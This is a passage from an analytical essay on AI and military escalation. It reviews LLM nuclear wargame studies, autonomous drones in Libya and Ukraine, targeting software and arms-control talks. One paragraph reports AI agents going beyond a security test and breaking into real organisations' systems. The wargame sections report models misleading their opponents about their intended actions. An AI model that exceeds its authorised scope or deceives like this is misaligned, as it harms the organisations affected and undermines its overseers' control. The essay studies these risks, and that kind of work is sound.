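Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the rules explain a good part of it. A side that conceded would lose territory whenever its opponent acted more firmly. A game could end in territorial victory, surrender or mutual destruction, or at the turn limit, but the two sides couldn't negotiate a settlement. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, backing down would make allies defect. In another, an enemy nuclear attack was imminent, and the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A human player who believed that briefing might well have launched too.

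The rules can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. The other 20 games all included tactical nuclear use. It is still strange that no model made even a symbolic concession in about 650 decisions, many of them by a side that was losing anyway.

### Accidents that only go up

The game included random accidents to represent technical failures, miscommunication and unauthorised acts. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, including a signal, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. That side knew this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action.

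Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and produced two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950), and an accident raised it one step. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes (725), and an accident raised them three steps. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack, on turn 4 of the scenario with the imminent enemy strike. Payne makes this distinction clear in the main text, but in some footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, and his table of how far each model escalated includes both accidents. Some of the tactical nuclear use may therefore also have been accidental.

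This part of the game isn't worth much as a forecast, because Payne set the accident rate himself. The models' responses to accidents are more interesting. None of them told the opponent that the escalation had been unintended, although the game prompted them to consider doing so. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate, much as the rival cabinet did in the strait.

Payne sees this as a well-known human bias, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character rather than their circumstances. But assuming intent was often reasonable in this game. When Claude took actions valued at more than 200, it exceeded its own signal 60 to 70 per cent of the time, far more often than accidents could explain. Even an honest explanation of an accident might not have helped much, because the player had already misled its opponent several times.

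### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in one of its five open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. If the deadline made no difference and the games were independent, a split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 140 times. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline.

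A safety test without a deadline would have missed this. We can't be sure that time pressure was the cause, though, because the deadline games also had different stories. In one, the winner took an entire mineral concession and the loser got nothing. In another, defeat meant the fall of the government and prison or execution for its leaders. Payne acknowledges that his design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

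### Where the escalation comes from

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models. In the scenario about wavering allies, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat, while GPT-5.2 playing against itself went no further than signalling. The rules and the briefing were the same, so the difference came from the models or from chance. Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. Panda and Reddie wrongly credit him with the opposite idea, that RLHF makes models escalate. The violence of GPT-4-Base, which had no RLHF, fits Payne's explanation.

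Panda and Reddie look for an explanation in the texts that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Schelling and Kahn, are about threats and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private meetings that never become training data. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2024.

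This is plausible, but it doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 was cautious in one set of games and reckless in the other, since its training was the same in both. A supporter could answer that a deadline makes the model draw on a different part of the literature it learned from. That may be right, but the theory could then explain almost any result, and testing it would require changing the training texts.

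In September 2026, League and Dawson suggested that the design of the game may lead AI players to escalate. They had AI players act for Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and let the players set their own aims and write their own moves. The players found ways out of the crisis, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players turned to nuclear weapons in earnest only when Red's instructions were to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

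There were only a few runs of each version. Suppose there were three runs without the instruction, all peaceful, and three with it, all nuclear. Even if the instruction had no effect, chance would divide the six runs that way one time in twenty. The setup also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it had no set goal and no menu. League and Dawson admit they don't know which difference mattered.

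An older result supports them. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, long before today's language models, play became more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. Those programs can't have learned this from Schelling's writing. One explanation is that they left out the moral and other non-material consequences of nuclear war, which Payne's scoring rule also leaves out.

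### The same game in Japanese

An experiment from August 2026 makes it harder to attribute all of the models' behavior to the game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) scripted nine rounds of a contest between two countries and asked nine models only for the move in the tenth and final round. The models advise Alpha, which has nuclear weapons. Beta has none and can't retaliate, so a launch wins immediately. The instructions mention that Alpha's leaders expect to win, but they don't mention civilians or morality.

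When Alpha was already far ahead and didn't need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language the model had to reason in, running each combination 30 times.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

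The model, the game and the goal were the same in all four cases, so the difference must have another cause. The training texts are a plausible one, because much Japanese writing about nuclear weapons concerns their victims. In the main experiment, when Alpha was ahead, Claude Sonnet used moral vocabulary in 80 per cent of its Japanese runs and 43 per cent of its English runs.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. No model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Claude Sonnet's launches also fell to zero in French when Alpha was ahead, and France has nuclear weapons of its own. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese than in English but more often in French, where it launched every time. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

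With Alpha ahead, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs under the ordinary English prompt, but in 93 per cent when an instruction to reason in English was added. Because one sentence unrelated to nuclear weapons can more than double the launch rate, a percentage from a single prompt in any of these studies is weak evidence of a model's general disposition.

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games, yet it launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs in every condition of Touchent's game, which is always in its last round and carries no risk of retaliation. GPT-5.2 therefore seems unlikely to have a fixed level of aggression across crises. The models, their training texts and the games probably all affect the results, but we cannot determine from these studies how much each contributes.

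### An experiment that could separate the causes

League and Dawson propose playing one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of one model. Players would either choose moves from a menu or write their own, and either receive a goal from the game or set their own. This would require few resources and test League and Dawson's explanation well. But it can't test the other two explanations, because using a single model keeps the training texts and the kind of RLHF fixed.

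Researchers could compare all three explanations by making six versions of a model whose weights are public. Two would get extra training on deterrence theory, two on the same amount of writing about de-escalation and ending wars, and two on unrelated text as a control. All six would learn to follow instructions, but only one of each pair would also get RLHF aimed at avoiding harm. Each version would play the four kinds of game that League and Dawson describe, which gives 24 combinations of version and game.

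With 22 runs of each combination, or 528 games, each kind of extra text would appear in 176 games. If nuclear weapons were used in 35 per cent of games with one kind of text and 50 per cent with another, a test of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. Testing whether a goal, for example, matters more for a model trained on deterrence theory would take more runs. The opponent should follow a fixed set of rules, because otherwise an aggressive model would provoke its opponent and make both look aggressive.

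If the game is the main cause, giving a side a goal should increase nuclear use in all six versions. If the training texts are the main cause, the versions trained on writing about de-escalation should be more restrained in all four kinds of game. If Payne is right about RLHF, the versions without it should escalate more, especially when the game sets no goal.

The design has weaknesses. Extra training doesn't remove what a model has already learned from strategy books, so even if new texts had little effect, the old ones could still be influencing it. Companies also carry out RLHF in different ways, so researchers would have to test several commercial models in the same games. And a single scenario may be unusual. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) sensibly widens the range by covering proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. Researchers could also usefully try a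 version of Payne's game in which the higher action no longer wins territory.

### Games without people

Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat games between models as wargames. Wargames are used to study human judgement under pressure, and organisers often learn as much from players' explanations afterwards as from their moves. A game between models produces data about models. More runs don't help, because, as League and Dawson point out, running one model a thousand times measures its bias very precisely but doesn't remove it.

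League and Dawson still want to call these games wargames, since they expect teams of people and AI to make many future decisions. A general shouldn't rely on two copies of Claude to predict how Beijing would respond to a blockade, but could learn a lot from one of these games about what an advisory program tends to recommend, provided the game used the same model and similar instructions. The published studies used commercial models with the researchers' own prompts, and models change quickly. By August, Touchent was already testing a newer Claude Sonnet than the one in Payne's tournament.

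Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation in the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier. This makes it hard to test a model against past crises, because a correct answer may only show that the model was trained on accounts of them. There is also no past nuclear war between two nuclear powers to test against.

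None of these studies measured how people would respond to the models' advice. The Israeli soldiers in the earlier experiments tended to distrust an AI's recommendations when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and they might be at least as wary of a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. A more useful game would give human leaders AI advisers. Half the teams could get a model that had escalated readily in simulations and the other half a model that hadn't, without being told which they had. If both groups made similar choices, a model's tendency to escalate when playing alone would matter much less than the headlines implied.

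## What autonomous systems have done in use

Unlike games and experiments, wars involve real weapons and governments that face real losses, but they produce poor data. Armies seldom disclose how a weapon found its target, and people on the ground can't tell by looking whether a drone is steering itself or has a pilot. Most of the evidence on autonomous weapons in combat comes from wreckage, from officials who have a stake in what it shows, and from journalists who depend on both.

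### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous case comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli began an offensive, with Turkish support, against a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. Turkey supplied weapons including the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that explodes at its target. An operator can fly it, or its software can recognise and attack vehicles and people.

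The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

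This is weaker than it sounds. The first sentence uses the word "or", so it would be true even if piloted aircraft had made every attack. The second describes what the weapons could do without a radio link, but not whether anyone used them that way. The passage gives no date or place for any attack by a Kargu-2, and it doesn't say that one killed anybody. The claim about programming has no footnote, although the paragraph refers to an annex on the drone.

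News outlets noticed the passage more than two months later. Axios reported in *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, but added "if confirmed" and said it wasn't clear whether anyone had died. Live Science put the possible deaths in its headline, *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. Military Africa (2021) dropped the "may" and reported that a drone had hunted down and killed a person without instructions to do so, although the original sentence had described only a capability.

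Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge that set out to correct the headlines. The article rightly points out that the UN report doesn't claim anyone died in an unsupervised attack, but it mistakenly says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the UN text, those words refer to Pantsir air-defence systems, so the "casualties" were mainly equipment.

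Turkish officials deny that the drones chose their own targets, but their accounts differ on whether people controlled the flight to the target. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites Turkish military sources who confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times. They said that the drones steered themselves to the target area and that operators then decided on each strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, conceded that autonomous attacks were technically possible but said that people controlled the flight to the target as well. According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive said that an operator presses a button and can still cancel the attack afterwards.

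The UN panel probably couldn't have settled the question. Its members worked mostly from a distance because of the fighting and the Covid pandemic, using testimony and social media, according to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. Somebody would have had to monitor a drone's radio signals during the flight to show that it had no operator. Zachary Kallenborn, an American drone researcher, thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use, but told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more doubtful, and noted that long-range rockets and howitzers were used in the same fighting, so it's difficult to attribute any death to a particular weapon.

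Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, considers the argument over the first killing misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argues that what matters is whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war, for instance by sparing soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Software might detect that a soldier has dropped a rifle, but it probably wouldn't detect an internal injury. The armed boat's inability to recognise a warning shot is the same weakness, because in both cases somebody is trying to stop the fighting in a way that the machine can't detect.

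The war in Libya widened in 2020 because of decisions people made. The UN panel credits Haftar's defeat in the west to Turkish technology as a whole, including howitzers, piloted drones and jammers. Russian MiG-29 and Su-24 jets appeared in May, and the panel says their deployment helped bring about a new stand-off. Haftar's backers had reason to send the jets because he was losing, and they would have had the same reason if an operator had approved every Kargu-2 strike.

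### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides have a strong motive to automate the last part of a drone attack. A typical small attack drone sends video to an operator, who steers it by radio. If the enemy jams the signal, the operator loses control and the drone usually misses.

Onboard guidance can steer a drone to its target after the control link fails, without choosing the target itself. For example, the operator picks out a truck on the screen while the link still works, and the software then keeps the truck in view and steers towards it. According to *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*, 24 Chasa's Bulgarian summary of New York Times reporting, this was the usual role of machine vision in attack drones until recently. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because a person selected the target.

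Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found that one or two drones with AI guidance can often destroy a target that would otherwise take eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. An army that needs 850 drones to destroy 100 targets without AI guidance might therefore need only about 150 with it, a large military benefit that few commanders would give up voluntarily.

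Software that searches for a target itself goes a step further. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Stepanenko (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and field drones with AI. By June 2026, drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cut off their operators, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

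Russia has gone further with the V2U, a drone that has no link to an operator. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run AI software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that the drones choose targets independently and coordinate in groups using visual markings. Ukrainian forces intercepted one on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*.

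Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, later reported the same arrangement on a cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya. One that hit a Ukrainian installation carried only a camera and a computer. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports his warning that a drone detector would no longer save people. Many detectors pick up radio signals, so a drone that doesn't communicate with an operator gives them little or nothing to detect. Beskrestnov also said that Russia and Ukraine were in the early stages of testing automatic target selection in combat.

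The two designs create different problems in a crisis. Nobody can recall a V2U after launch, but the commander who launches it knows that. If a drone starts choosing its own targets when its link fails, the enemy's jamming determines when human control ends. Suppose the rival navy in the strait jams the four armed boats because it considers jamming safer than shooting. If the boats' software responds to a lost link by searching for targets, the jamming makes them more dangerous. The captain could avoid this by having the boats return home or hold their fire when they lose contact. In a war, though, that setting would let the enemy disable them with a jammer, which is the problem drone makers in Ukraine are trying to solve.

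Jamming encourages autonomy, which makes jamming less useful and forces each side to find another defence. This feedback loop runs over months and years. Beskrestnov expects Russia's long-range Shahed drones to start identifying targets with AI too. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he says Ukraine will need a similar solution once jamming covers the whole of Russia. This cycle resembles the arms race in Richardson's equations more than a flash war, because people decide on each step and have time to think about it. But it will probably leave both armies with many more autonomous weapons in the next crisis than they had in the last one.

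### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had picked its own target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives a detailed summary.

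Ukrainian officers and experts told the newspaper that Russian operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station. On the final stretch its software, which had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, selected a target. The drone apparently failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the target. Some later accounts, such as Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, say that the drone struck the station.

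Accounts also differ on how much the operators chose. The Insider says they picked the station, while 24 Chasa says they sent the drone to a certain area and the software chose the specific target. The phrase "AI chose the target" covers both accounts, but they could put the weapon in different categories. If the operators chose the station, the software only decided which part of it to hit, and the weapon could arguably count as semi-autonomous. If they chose only a district and a class of object, such as propane tanks, the drone meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

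The physical evidence is much better than in Libya. Investigators found a camera and a small computer in the wreckage but no antenna, so an operator could hardly have steered the drone at the end of its flight. The missing antenna alone doesn't prove that the software chose the target, because a missile that compares the ground with stored pictures of a target a person picked doesn't need an antenna either. The data that researchers recovered from one of the computers is stronger evidence, because it included code listing the kinds of object that the system should recognise and attack. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but it didn't confirm what the software had done. We depend on Ukrainian investigators for that, and they have the wreckage, but their country is a party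 to the war.

As with the Kargu-2, claims differ about what was new. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That claim is bolder because it also covers soldiers, and investigators rarely examine the wreckage of every drone that hits a trench. According to Beskrestnov, V2Us had already attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

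The earlier attacks also suggest that the choice of target was less independent than it first appears. If Russian engineers trained software to look for propane tanks, somebody had presumably already decided that petrol stations were worth attacking. The drone pursued the kind of target its makers had trained it to pursue, and was bad at avoiding buildings. It didn't turn against them, as the machines do in *Terminator*, though a Ukrainian air-defence commander, Colonel Serhii Minaev, said after the strike that people would be living in that film in a few years.

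The Insider's account doesn't link the strike to any wider escalation, and the software's role is unlikely to have caused one. Russia was already attacking Ukrainian cities. To Ukraine's leaders, the deaths resulted from a Russian decision to send an armed drone to a petrol station, as they would have if a pilot had been flying it. The drone could also explode only once, whereas a faulty boat in the strait could keep attacking.

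### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, AI was used for decision support, helping people choose targets. The magazine +972 reported in 2024, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that software called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its software as a tool for analysts.

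If the officers' account is right, human approval was often close to a formality, and little prevented automation bias. Such software can intensify a war by supplying targets faster than analysts could find them. This is a form of vertical escalation, but it depends on commanders who want more targets and accept the risk to bystanders.

Public information doesn't establish whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 Iran war. We don't know whether software proposed the building as a target, whether it relied on out-of-date information, or how carefully anyone checked. An analyst with an old map could have made the same mistake. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the public often can't tell how far people were involved in a particular attack.

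Some decision-support systems now reportedly include language models, and language models have overstepped their limits in tests. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) went beyond a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Developers therefore can't rely on instructions and technical barriers to keep such agents within their authorised scope. But we can't infer from this how weapons will behave, because the agents were general-purpose programs working on hacking tasks. A drone that looks for propane tanks has a narrow task and probably can't plan a way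 around its restrictions.

### A weak test for a nuclear crisis

Opposing autonomous systems did not escalate against each other in any of these cases. The closest thing to a fight between machines took place near Zaporizhzhia in late June 2026, when Ukrainian units used interceptor drones to shoot down AI-equipped Molniyas, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). But a drone that searches for propane tanks doesn't shoot back at an interceptor. Its response factor in the earlier model of an exchange of fire is zero, so the exchange ends after one shot. A flash war needs weapons on both sides that respond to incoming fire by firing again, like the boats and shore batteries in the strait. One-way attack drones don't do this, however many an army launches, so we can learn little from their record about weapons that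 do.

It would also be hard to tell whether a machine's mistake had made one of these wars worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side launches an average of 200 attacks a day and the daily total varies by about 14 through chance alone. If a mistaken strike by the other side's drone led to ten extra attacks in revenge, that day's total would still look normal. Even a historian who knew the average exactly would need about 16 such mistakes, each with a known date, to have a four in five chance of detecting the effect. Real attacks come in waves, so the number needed would be larger. A single revenge attack would be obvious in a peaceful strait, where there are normally no attacks.

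In a crisis, that first attack also crosses a limit both sides have so far respected, and Smoke's theory suggests that this matters more than the number of dead. Russia and Ukraine crossed that limit years before the strike on Zaporizhzhia. Each government already assumes the other means to attack it, so a machine's mistake barely changes its view. In the strait, the rival cabinet doesn't yet know whether it is at war, and it might conclude that it is if a trawler is sunk.

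Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and neither did Libya's rival forces, so these cases can't show whether a leader who feared losing a nuclear arsenal would wait to find out if an attack was a malfunction. That fear could make the leader more careful or more hasty, and we can't be sure whether relying on these wars would lead us to overestimate or underestimate the risk of escalation.

Combat provides good evidence of how armies use the technology. Under pressure from jamming, Russia fitted cheap civilian computers to drones and used them near civilians while the system was still experimental. Horowitz argues that militaries won't trust software that fails, but that didn't hold for a cheap drone that couldn't avoid a building. Such mistakes would be more serious in a crisis between nuclear powers, though only if the commanders on the spot realised they were in one.

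### Rules on human control

Several governments are moving towards less human control over individual attacks. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor, citing the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

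The official's argument is reasonable for a war in which jamming cuts the link to every drone. It is weaker for a peacetime patrol, when waiting for human approval usually does little harm and an unwanted shot could start a war. A government could let software choose targets only after fighting has begun, and require human approval for everything before that. The hard part would be deciding when a clash at sea counts as the start of a war, and who has the authority to change the setting.

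The United States has no such general requirement to drop, because Directive 3000.09 already allows weapons that choose their own targets. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and Semafor describes Washington as pushing for fully autonomous weapons guided by AI. But a senior special operations officer warned troops to make sure that AI doesn't use force anywhere they haven't intended.

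At the United Nations, a larger group of countries wants binding limits. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva for a review conference. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

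Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, although it is developing autonomous weapons.

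A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where no country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Supporters could therefore try to write a treaty elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. But Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would do little to prevent a clash between their forces.

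In 2021 the Red Cross told diplomats, in a statement that Rešlová reprints, that autonomous weapons increase the risk of escalation. It said that armed forces were then using them mostly against certain kinds of military object, in areas without civilians and under close human supervision. The drone in Zaporizhzhia met none of those conditions. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

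A ban on targeting people might not have covered that drone, because its software searched for propane tanks. It wouldn't cover the boats in the strait either, since they attack objects that look like missile boats. In both cases, the proposed restrictions would matter more than such a ban. They include limits on where, for how long and on what scale a weapon can operate, and a requirement that people can switch it off in time. A drone without an antenna could not meet that requirement. A limit on scale could work much like the cap on total automatic fire in the earlier model.

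## Science fiction as a forecast of military AI

After the strike on Zaporizhzhia, Colonel Minaev compared the near future to *Terminator*, and many people think of the same film when military AI comes up. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued that this habit distorts the judgement even of people who know the film isn't true. He called it generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating events in a story as observations of how the world works.

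### Invented precedents

When Yudkowsky talked about advanced AI, people would ask whether it hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical precedent. Few people take the films as prophecy, though. *Terminator 2* sets its nuclear war on 29 August 1997, and Yudkowsky pointed out that filmgoers didn't spend that day in fallout shelters.

Iran did not widen the war after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, which is a small piece of evidence about how governments respond to accidents. A film doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because the screenwriter decides how the government responds.

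Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, we multiply the odds of a claim by the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Studios would make films about rebellious machines whether or not real machines were likely to rebel, because audiences enjoy them. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and watching such a film should barely change the odds.

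Yudkowsky thought that stories influence people partly by setting the starting point for their thinking. If a million accounts of how military AI might develop seemed equally plausible, singling out one would take about twenty yes-or-no questions, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Terminator* has skipped those questions and started with an account that a film studio picked. The discussion then turns to who would win a war between people and machines instead of what an armed boat should do when it loses its radio link.

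Yudkowsky admitted that he had once treated fiction as evidence himself. In an argument about brain implants, he said that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had performed badly only because he had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was citing a fictional person.

The strength of this effect is uncertain. Yudkowsky relied partly on studies of priming, in which brief exposure to a word or image influences later judgements. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several of the best-known results.

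### What a plot needs

Stories also leave out events for reasons unrelated to their likelihood. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias", the tendency to overestimate the probability of scenarios that make a good story. A film in which humanity died out without warning, and nothing replaced it, wouldn't be much fun to watch, but he thought this could be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots.

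A plot usually needs a villain with motives. Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films, decides that people are a threat, but an autonomous boat can mistake a trawler for a warship without any motive. A plot also benefits from a single turning point, such as Skynet becoming self-aware at 2:14 in the morning. Real armed forces hand over control more gradually, through changes such as an exemption for weapons that defend ships or a new setting for drones that lose contact with their operators.

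Stories also need heroes who have a chance of winning. The physicist and novelist John Cramer observed in 1990 that a technology with too much power spoils the suspense. He added that a writer has to follow a few characters, although real technological revolutions involve thousands of people. A flash war would meet neither requirement, because the boats and shore batteries in the strait would finish fighting before any character understood what was happening, leaving the characters very little to do.

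These requirements lead writers to both overstate and understate the risk of disaster. Writers skip an armed boat's uneventful patrols, which makes disasters look more common than they are, but they also skip disasters too dull for a story. Bostrom therefore suggested lowering our confidence in dramatic scenarios and raising it in boring ones, and he thought this might increase our estimate of the total risk.

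### Skynet and the strait

*Terminator 2* is mainly about machine revolt, one of the four ways to lose control. The pseudonymous essayist skluug, who defends the comparison with real AI, quotes a short speech in which a cyborg explains the history of Skynet. The government funds the system and takes human decisions out of strategic defence. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back.

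The scene goes on to explain, in a line or two that people seldom mention, that Skynet launches nuclear missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies in America. This works only if the Russians can't tell, or don't care, whether a machine or a president ordered the attack. Their counterattack would be human escalation. The rival cabinet in the strait has the same difficulty telling whether a person or a machine decided to sink the trawler.

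A flash war needs two automated forces that react to each other, but the film has only one, Skynet. Skynet also has no fault and hits what it aims at, unlike a runaway weapon. The heroes try to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but the two navies in the strait would gain more from a limit on automatic fire and a credible way to tell each other about accidents.

Other stories come closer to those problems. In *Fail Safe*, a 1962 novel filmed in 1964, an equipment fault sends American bombers towards Moscow, and Soviet jamming keeps the crews from checking their orders. This resembles the petty officer's problem with the jammed stop order. Someone who thinks first of *Fail Safe* will have different worries from someone who thinks first of *The Terminator*, though neither has learned anything new about real weapons.

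Scharre said on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that robots building and launching other robots weren't likely in the near future. He said the real change was in where people are involved.

### The arithmetic of detail

Details make a story more convincing, but each one that has to come true makes the whole story less likely. Suppose the rival navy jams the four boats in the strait, the boats start choosing their own targets, one of them sinks a coastguard cutter, the shore batteries return fire, and the rival cabinet orders an air strike. If each event has a 70 per cent chance given those before it, the whole sequence has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). A listener who agrees that each step is likely may well conclude that the whole story is likely too.

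Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that even professionals can judge a detailed story more probable than one of the events in it. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The invasion story can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 per cent for the story and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

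They found the same pattern, with a smaller gap, among 245 Canadian students. The students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1 per cent.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, the figure rose to 50 per cent. A screenwriter who gives a computer a reason to attack may therefore make an attack seem more likely, even though an attack for one particular reason cannot be more likely than an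 attack for any reason.

Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that such errors shrink when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Wording may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students bet on sequences of coloured die rolls, and the instructions didn't mention probability. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65 per cent preferred a longer sequence to a shorter one, even though the longer one could never appear without the shorter one inside it. Still, Gigerenzer's point suggests that a useful check on a scenario is to ask how many of 1,000 such patrols would end in an air strike.

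### *Slaughterbots*, one assumption at a time

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and other campaigners made the short film *Slaughterbots*, and people on both sides have argued about its plot in some detail. CNAS (2017), the research institute where Scharre worked, describes a plot in which armed forces build tiny drones that fly up to a person's head and set off an explosive, and terrorists obtain the drones and carry out mass killings around the world.

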